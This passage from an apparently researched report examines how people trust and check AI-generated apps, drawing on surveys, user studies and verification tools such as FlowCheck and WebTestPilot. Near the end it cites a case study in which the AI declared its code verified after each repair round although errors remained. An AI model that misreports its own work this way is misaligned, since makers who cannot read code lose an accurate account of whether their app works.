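| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

People who asked Claude to make something gave it more direction but expressed less doubt about the result. With samples this large, even the smallest of these differences is unlikely to be due to chance.

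The 3.1-point drop in questioning when Claude produced something would probably be larger if the comparison included only conversations with similar amounts of refinement. Across all the conversations, users who refined the result were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not. Refinement was more common when Claude produced something, so questioning should have been about 9% more common too, other things being equal.

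Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished when it looks finished. This would fit the theories of first impressions, but the study did not measure how polished the products looked. Another possible explanation is that the tasks differed, since someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking about a legal problem.

The most important rival explanation is that people test the product outside the chat. A maker can open an app and try it, or show it to a colleague, without this appearing in the log. The counts could also miss some checks that do lead to a message. If a maker tries a discount code and tells Claude that the total hasn't changed, the classifier might record this as refining the result, although the maker has found a fault.

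This explanation is plausible for apps, since vibe coders judge them mainly by running them, but it is less reassuring about faults that running an app doesn't reveal. A maker who tests every button may still not ask whether Claude had been told that strangers could reach the site. In the security audit of 200 live apps, more than half of the flaws were missing safeguards that the prompt had not mentioned. Identifying missing context, the behaviour that fell the most, is one of the few ways a maker who can't read code can discover such an omission.

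The published figures combine apps with documents and other products, so the pattern for apps alone could differ. An app-building company could compare makers' conversations with records of what they did in the preview. This could show whether makers who rarely question the AI check the app by trying more of its functions before publishing. If they try no more functions than other makers, they are probably checking less.

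### How trust changes during a build

People's accounts suggest that trust often begins with a quick success. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) collected 518 descriptions of vibe coding from 101 blogs, forum posts, articles and similar sources. Of the 132 descriptions of the experience, 64% were about rapid success and a feeling of momentum, 13% were about repeated prompting, which took hundreds of attempts on some projects, and 11% were about a project breaking down or being abandoned.

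A further 132 descriptions concerned checking:

| What the description showed | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Skipping tests and reviews | 36% |
| Testing or editing the code carefully | 29% |
| Trusting the code without checking it | 18% |
| Asking the AI to check its own work | 10% |
| Other practices | 7% |

These are shares of descriptions, not of people. They probably overstate how often people skip checks, because the review excluded experienced developers who had supervised the AI carefully. Some descriptions also came from writers commenting on other people's habits. This could help explain why skipping checks was prominent in the review even though participants in the later survey generally denied doing it.

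The review also suggests that people can skip checks without thinking highly of the code. Of 114 descriptions of quality, 68% presented the code as fast to produce but flawed, and only 3% as clean and well made. Many people evidently considered the speed worth the flaws. But the descriptions of quality and of checking may come from different people, so this doesn't prove that the people who skipped checks knowingly accepted bad code.

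Sarkar and Drosos analysed in detail videos of four programmers who talked through their decisions as they built software. One, who was making animated diagrams, accepted the AI's code with little inspection. He said it would be "a little bonkers" if a complex animation worked. When it did, he was delighted and said it was exactly what he had asked for.

His increased trust was reasonable because people can see nearly everything that matters about an animation by watching it, which is rarely true of an app.

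Trust also varied by task. The programmer with the diagrams switched between AI models when an animation came out badly. Another preferred one model for building a web page and a different one for writing its text. A failure could therefore reduce their trust in one model for one kind of work, but not in AI generally. Similarly, operators in the factory simulations lost trust only in the controller that had failed.

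When something went wrong, the programmers could usually find out more than the screen showed. One saw a blank page, opened the browser's developer tools and found an error message. The same programmer later realised the app was trying to connect to the wrong database and corrected the settings by hand. Another formed theories about the cause of each error, tested them in the browser or the code, then told the AI what to fix. When the app worked again, the programmers had some reason to believe they had removed the cause.

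A maker without these skills has to repair trust differently. In the 2026 survey, non-developers were more likely than professionals to prompt again after an error, and to give up because they could not understand the code. Prompting again often works, and may be the most efficient response. But the maker can't tell from the error message disappearing whether the underlying fault is fixed. After each of the first three rounds of repairs to Moltbook, strangers could still access or change data, and ordinary users would have noticed nothing.

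Problems during the build may even make the maker overconfident. Someone who has seen five errors and watched the AI fix them all may feel that the app has been well tested, when they have tested only the parts where errors appeared. One source in the 2025 review similarly warned that using the same AI to create errors and then fix them gives a false sense of security.

Sarkar and Drosos conclude that the programmers mostly avoided trusting the AI too much, because they kept reviewing and testing its work. Without independent tests of the finished programs, we can't tell whether their checks caught the important faults.

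The programmers were also performing for an audience. This may have made them sound more enthusiastic, and it changed what they did. One decided not to test a connection to another service, saying "let's just wing it", apparently to keep the video moving. All the videos date from spring 2025 or earlier, and today's coding agents do far more work between human decisions. Everyone in the sample had programming experience, so the study offers no direct evidence of how a non-programmer regains trust after a failure.

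### Experienced developers who keep control

Professional developers often work differently from the popular image of vibe coding. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers use coding agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience.

The developers divided the work into pieces small enough to inspect. Two had plans with more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median developer of the 13 gave the agent fewer than two steps per prompt. Working in small steps limits how much unchecked work can build up, whereas a prompt-to-app system may write the screens, server code and database before the maker sees anything.

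The developers read the code more closely when they knew the subject well. Nine had the agent write code within their area of expertise, and all nine carefully reviewed every change. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead and did not always read its code, but they watched its decisions and the program's output with suspicion. Two refused to let it install extra software packages, and one used a debugger to trace faulty behaviour. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program worked.

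Even experienced developers therefore relied more on a program's behaviour to judge it when they lacked the relevant knowledge. They still had general skills that most makers lack, such as knowing to be wary of unnecessary packages. Thirteen people are too few to show how common this shift is, but the results suggest that programmers don't judge every program equally well.

In the survey, developers described which tasks suited agents. The counts below show how many considered agents suitable or unsuitable for each.

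| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, small tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Work that needs knowledge of the business or field | 2 | 15 |
| Producing code in one attempt, with no changes or checks | 5 | 23 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

Someone who publishes the first version of a medication app without testing it would be using AI in several ways these developers warned against. They gave their opinions between August and October 2025. Newer models can handle much more complex work, but somebody still needs to know what the app should do.

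The paper's title overstates its evidence. Huang and colleagues found developers through their own networks and through AI projects on GitHub, and people may be more careful while a researcher is watching. Fawzy and colleagues found 54 professionals who did vibe code, fewer than half of whom always checked the result. Some developers in Huang and colleagues' own survey also considered vibe coding acceptable for prototypes, so a developer who reads every line of a payment system may read none of a weekend project.

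Careful habits also don't guarantee correct software. One developer said an agent had helped him finish a migration in three days instead of about two weeks, and that he didn't think his team had found a single bug since. This is encouraging, but the software could still have bugs the team hasn't noticed.

### Why developers use AI they say they don't trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one of the largest surveys of developers. Its 2026 survey received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered a question about trust in the output of AI tools (Stack Overflow, 2026).

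| Answer, paraphrased | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I don't trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that include some trust and reports a rise from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. This comparison is misleading because the answer options changed. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% of developers in the 2025 survey distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it, and 3% trusted it highly. Someone who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could hold the same view in 2026 and still say that they trust it when they can easily verify the output.

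Trust may well have risen as the tools improved, but these questions can't show by how much. Very few developers expressed strong trust in either year, and in 2026 only one in fifteen trusted AI with important decisions.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of developers who use AI coding tools use them daily. Its retrospective, *A look back before we look forward* (2026), puts the share of developers using AI tools at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, though trust in AI's accuracy fell in 2025.

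Google's 2025 DORA survey of software teams found a similar combination of wide use and limited trust. Among respondents, 90% used AI at work, and 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated (Google Cloud, 2025). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever* reports that only 24% had a lot or a great deal of trust, and that Google calls this combination a "trust paradox".

It is less of a paradox if developers can check the output cheaply. Suppose a developer needs 30 minutes to write a piece of code by hand, or six minutes to have an AI write it and check the result. If the AI's version is wrong, the developer throws it away and writes the code by hand. When the AI is right with probability p, the expected time is

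6 + 30 × (1 − p) minutes.

If the AI is right 70% of the time, the job takes 15 minutes on average, half as long as writing the code by hand. The AI saves time as long as it is right more than 20% of the time, so a developer could distrust most of its output and still use it all day.

This depends on the check being quick and reliable. If the developer can't recognise a wrong answer, accepting the AI's output takes very little time, but 30% of the accepted work is faulty. The most popular answer in the 2026 survey, trusting output when it is easy to verify, makes sense for people who can verify it. A maker who can't read code can easily check the colour of a button, but can't easily check who has access to the database.

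Developers also seem to prefer using AI for work where they can recognise its mistakes. In 2026, 67% of those developing with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, while only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Makers who publish an app from a prompt-to-app system rely on it for both kinds of work.

Other causes probably contribute. Many developers use AI because their employers expect it. Habit, curiosity and time pressure can also lead people to accept code they don't trust. The averages may also combine enthusiasts who use AI for hours with sceptics who use it occasionally. In 2026, 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents.

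Non-developers may use an app they only partly trust simply because they might otherwise have no app. When Fawzy and colleagues asked whether vibe coding let people build software they could not otherwise have built, the median non-developer strongly agreed, while the median professional was neutral. A professional who distrusts the AI can write the code by hand.

### What people say would earn their trust

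Surveys about AI answers suggest that people value evidence they can check, but don't always check it. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. Only 16% said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check the sources of AI answers, although others may have checked elsewhere. Similarly, most participants in the chatbot experiment never opened a link.

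Usefulness may also affect trust. In the British survey, heavy users who found their AI model more helpful also rated it more trustworthy. This would be reasonable if accurate models are more helpful, but people might also find a model helpful because they hadn't noticed its mistakes.

When Fawzy and colleagues asked the 162 vibe coders what would make AI-generated code easier and safer to trust, the most common theme was reliability, which included working code, early warnings of errors and suggestions for fixing them. Many also wanted clear explanations of what the code did, or to see more of what the AI was doing and get more guidance while it wrote the code. People at all levels of experience made similar requests.

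Safety, privacy and control of risks was the least common theme, although nine in ten of the live apps in the security audit had a flaw that an attacker could exploit. People may ask mainly for protection against problems they have already had. Makers see error messages as they build an app, but they may not notice that its database is open to strangers.

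## Trials of tools that help users check generated apps

A checking tool can make people trust apps more in general, or it can make their trust depend more on whether an app works. Only the second effect helps them tell which apps work. Labeling every app "Verified" would probably raise trust, so a trial that measures only how much users trust apps could make a tool look successful even if it didn't help them in this way.

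Suppose people rely on 60 of 100 correct apps and 40 of 100 faulty ones. One tool raises these numbers to 90 and 75, while another changes them to 65 and 15. The first tool greatly increases trust but barely improves people's ability to tell correct apps from faulty ones (d' rises from 0.51 to 0.61). The second raises d' to 1.42, even though people rely on fewer apps in total (80 instead of 100). When many apps are faulty, a good checker should make people trust apps less on average.

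A trial can separate these effects only if people use the tool on both working and faulty products. Most recent trials have either run a tool on known faults without users, or asked users about a tool without checking whether they were right to trust its output.

### How FlowCheck turns a click into a check

FlowCheck, the tool by Vir and colleagues, lets a maker state what an action should do and then checks the code for that behavior. For example, the maker of an online shop could state that the cart count should change whenever somebody adds a charger.

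FlowCheck first adds identifiers to any buttons, boxes and labels in the code that lack them. CodeQL, an analysis program, then turns the code into a database that records, among other things, the orders in which instructions can run and where each value comes from.

The maker opens the app with an overlay on top and fills in the template "When I take [action], these update: [component]". She clicks the charger's "add" button for the action and the cart count for the component. FlowCheck converts her clicks into a rule in its own notation, which she doesn't have to learn:

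P(w(cartCount) | A(addCharger)) = 1.

A(addCharger) is the action of pressing the button, w(cartCount) means that the code writes a value to the cart count, and the vertical bar means "given that". The rule therefore means that whenever someone presses the button, the code must write to the cart count. FlowCheck currently handles only the values 1, for "always", and 0, for "never", and doesn't estimate a probability despite the P.

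FlowCheck next finds the function that runs when someone presses the button, and sends two queries to the database. The first searches the function for a route that writes to the cart count, and the second searches for a route that reaches the end without writing to it. The rule passes if only the first query finds one.

For example, the function might update the count for ordinary customers but show members "Added!" without updating it. The first query would succeed, but the second would find the members' route, so the rule would fail. A maker who tested the shop without logging in as a member would see nothing wrong.

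Another rule, P(w(cartCount) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 0, means that applying a promotional code must never change the number of items in the cart. A rule that data must survive a reload passes only if the code both saves the data and reads it back when the page opens.

The word "always" can make a rule stricter than the maker intends. If the charger is out of stock, a correct shop should leave the cart count unchanged, but that would break the rule as written. FlowCheck's language allows conditions, but the maker would have to think of adding one for this case.

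### What FlowCheck found and what it can't check

Vir and colleagues wrote 14 to 21 rules for each of their four test apps, then had an AI agent break about half of them. FlowCheck flagged all 30 planted violations and raised no false alarms. Three AI models also looked for bugs in the same code, each with three prompts of increasing detail. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, finding 26 of the 30 violations with the most detailed prompt.

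The models were good at detecting faults within a small block of code, but often missed those that involved several branches or two separate functions. In the copy of Amazon, for instance, applying a promotional code cleared a summary that the checkout later needed. Models sometimes detected a planted fault but dismissed it. One classified a "favourite" button that did nothing for some customers as not a defect, on the grounds that that part of the code would never run.

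This comparison favours FlowCheck because it had the exact rules that the agent had broken, while the models had at most a list of features and common edge cases. The perfect score shows that FlowCheck reliably translates rules into queries, but a real maker would have to think of the rules first. The rules could also fully express only 11 of the 23 failures in the researchers' earlier study of generated apps, so FlowCheck's coverage is narrower than the score suggests.

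An AI could help write the rules. When the three models wrote rules for the Amazon copy, many of the rules were invalid, mostly because of wrong names or syntax. But writing them seemed to help the models find faults. Of the seven faults planted in that app, Claude found six instead of five, DeepSeek five instead of three, and Gemini four instead of three.

FlowCheck analyses code without running it, so it can't fully check apps that use frameworks such as React, which build the page while the app runs. Most generated web apps use such frameworks. FlowCheck also has trouble with drag-and-drop, exact values and timing. For example, it could confirm that a shop's total depends on the promotional code, but not that the discount is 20% rather than 2%.

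For the medication app, FlowCheck could check that pressing "taken" saves something, but not that the phone buzzes at 12:30 a.m. Its language also has no way to refer to a second user, so a maker couldn't specify that strangers must not open her father's records.

Non-programmers haven't tested FlowCheck yet, although Vir and colleagues plan a study with vibe coders. We don't know whether app makers can write useful rules, how long it would take them, or how seeing an app pass would affect their trust in it.

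### Tests that operate the app

An AI can also test the app by using it in a browser, which can reveal wrong values that FlowCheck would miss. *WebTestPilot* does this from requirements written in ordinary language. It splits each requirement into conditions, actions and expected results, and extracts structured records of what the pages show, such as each product's name, price and quantity. After adding a camera to a cart, it can check that the subtotal has risen by the camera's price.

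The tool found 96% of 100 faults planted in four web apps, and 96% of the faults it reported were real. It also found eight bugs during development on a no-code platform, which lets people build software without programming.

In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI testers a harder task that is closer to a maker's situation. They used Lovable to build 100 apps, and human annotators wrote a checklist for each and recorded which items failed. The AI testers received only the original request for each app, so they had to decide what to test.

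GPT-5.1, the best of ten models overall, found 33% of the faults, and only 26% of the faults it reported were real. The models' checklists typically covered about 80% of the apps' basic functions but only about half of the logical constraints, such as a rule against booking the same room twice. GPT-5.1's checklists covered 63% of all items, so it probably passed many faulty functions that it tested, as well as missing faults in those it left out.

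Clear requirements appear to help an AI find faults, but not necessarily avoid false alarms. Given the same written requirements as *WebTestPilot*, the best competing tool found 69% of the faults, but only 26% of its reports were correct. The strict comparison of values probably explains much of the difference.

False alarms are especially troublesome for makers who can't read code. If three in four warnings are wrong, a maker may ask the AI to repair parts that already work, or learn to ignore the warnings. Kong and colleagues tested models from early 2026 or before, and current ones would probably do much better. These figures measure the tools' accuracy, not how makers would respond to their reports.

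### Verification features that raise trust

In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), Yoon, Kim and colleagues measured users' trust but not accuracy. They built a chatbot prototype with three features for checking its answers. "Source" looks for matching content in documents the user supplied, "double check" looks for it on the web, and "compare" shows answers from several AI models.

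Twenty people with experience in user-experience design had to choose one problem with Netflix's interface that deserved a redesign. They did this first with existing chatbots and then with the prototype. After each round they rated the tools on five items, each scored −1, 0 or 1, for a total between −5 and 5. The average total was −0.1 for the chatbots and 3.65 for the prototype.

Only two of the five items concerned trust or confidence in the results, though these improved the most. The others covered efficiency, control, and knowing how and when to use the tool. Because everyone used the existing chatbots first, some of the improvement could also have come from practice. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge having too few participants to establish statistical significance.

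Accuracy would have been hard to measure on this task, since nobody can say which Netflix problem is the right one to choose. The study therefore can't show whether the features helped people reject wrong answers. They may have, because three participants said they hadn't thought to look for evidence when using the existing chatbots. But the features could also increase trust in a wrong answer, because "compare" will make a mistake look well supported if several AI models make it.

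### Showing each step

A tool can also show users what an AI is doing before the AI finishes. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested PISTA, an AI agent that pauses after each important change to a spreadsheet. It explains the change, shows the formula and affected cells, and lets the user correct that step alone. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with PISTA and another with an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once.

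| Average per session | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant details in the user's explanation of the AI's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

Participants understood the work better with PISTA, and the difference in their explanations was statistically significant. They also wrote fewer and shorter requests. But the finished spreadsheets were hardly better, and the difference in issues detected was small for a study of 16 people. That count includes issues the tool pointed out, so it doesn't show how many more users found themselves. Only six participants used the feature that displayed the formulas.

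In interviews, participants consistently said they trusted PISTA more. One said that because of this trust they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Another kept checking by hand and still trusted it more. Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in each step creates the conditions for calibrated trust. This is plausible, but they didn't compare trust in correct and faulty spreadsheets, and the results barely improved even though trust increased.

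People may do little testing even with step-by-step help. In *TableTalk* (2025), participants built spreadsheets with an AI assistant and with a comparison tool. They rarely tested the results from either tool, and evaluators found formula errors in spreadsheets made with both. One participant responded to a faulty formula by repeatedly telling the AI what it should do, without inspecting the formula.

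An older experiment, *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), came closer to measuring discrimination. It gave some programmers a display of the values inside AI-written code as it ran. Programmers failed to judge the AI's suggestions properly in six cases, all in the group without the display. In three they accepted faulty code, and in the other three they couldn't confirm in time whether the code worked. The drop in both kinds of failure suggests better discrimination, but on each task the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.206).

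People's opinion of an aid is a poor substitute for testing whether it works. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), people rated AI-rewritten error messages clearer and more helpful than the standard ones, but the rewritten messages didn't reliably help them fix the errors.

### Making people pause

Some tools deliberately slow users down. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* summarises research finding that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to work on a problem before seeing the AI's answer, but this takes more effort. People also rely on AI more when checking it is harder. Sabouri and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people performed worse with the less demanding systems but preferred them. A company that chose features by customer satisfaction might therefore remove pauses that help users.

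Trials that make users pause over AI-written code mainly concern learning. *Flowcode* (2026) removed the "copy" button and left blanks in the code for users to fill in, which one user said led them to read it line by line. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) compared seven ways of making learners engage with code in a trial of 82 people, then tested improved versions of the best two on 42. One of the two brought people's opinion of their own coding ability closer to their actual ability without increasing mental effort. However, better-calibrated trust in themselves may not help people notice a fault in an app.

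Pausing to read the code doesn't help people who can't read code. They would need the pause to come with a check they can do themselves, such as "Add a tablet for half past midnight and check that the phone buzzes" in a pill reminder app. A general reminder to be careful is unlikely to be enough, since the business users Virk and Liu studied missed serious flaws despite a warning on every task and a bonus for finding them.

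*Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes a more structured procedure, in which a non-developer and a developer repeatedly tested an app and asked the AI for repairs. After every round, the AI stated that its code was verified, although errors remained. The pair eventually considered the app free of bugs. The non-developer did about 80% of the work, which is encouraging, but one case can't show what they would have found without the developer.

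### Whether users will simply trust the checker

The main objection to all these tools is that people who trust an app uncritically will trust its checker uncritically too. In their 2025 review, Fawzy and colleagues found that some vibe coders already ask the AI to check its own work.

Even programmers have trouble judging the checks that an AI writes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied 86 people who could read Python, two-thirds of them professional developers. Participants judged assertions, which are short lines of code that raise an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. Half of the assertions were wrong.

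Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, which gives a d' of about 0.6. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement, and more experienced programmers did no better. Participants took an average of 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

Plain-language explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of the rule, participants were more confident but less accurate than with no explanation, judging 54% of the assertions correctly rather than 63%. Kaufman and colleagues treat that drop in accuracy as anecdotal. FlowCheck's rules about buttons and totals may be easier to judge than Python, but makers could still approve bad rules if an AI proposes them.

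Defenders of tools like FlowCheck can reply that deterministic checks fail predictably. The same code and rule always produce the same result, and the designers can list in advance what the tool doesn't cover. AI judges are less predictable. *WebTestPilot* reports that five models, each shown the same screen ten times and asked whether the cart contained only one item, together gave seven different answers. A maker can also rerun a fixed rule after every change and catch a new feature that breaks the cart count, long after she has stopped testing the count by hand.

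This is a good reason to prefer deterministic checks where possible, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because users may not know the limits that designers know. Suppose half of all apps have a fault, and a checker catches 48% of these faults with no false alarms. FlowCheck might achieve roughly that if the 23 failures were typical and makers wrote every relevant rule. An app that passed would then have a 66% chance of working, or 57% if makers thought of only half the rules.

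A user who treated a pass from the checker as proof that the app works would be badly overconfident. They could end up worse off than without the checker if they stopped running their own tests and those tests would have caught more faults.

A narrowly worded result might reduce this risk. For example, a tool could report, "The cart count changes whenever someone adds a charger. We did not check prices, timing, or who can see orders." Nobody seems to have tested whether such wording works. Siddeeq and colleagues reviewed publications up to September 2026 and still list the evaluation of safeguards as future work.

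A trial could give non-programmers working apps, apps with faults the checker can detect, and apps with faults it can't, and let half of them use the checker. If the checker is useful, those participants will rely less on the apps whose faults it detects. If the objection is right, they will also rely more on the apps whose faults it misses.
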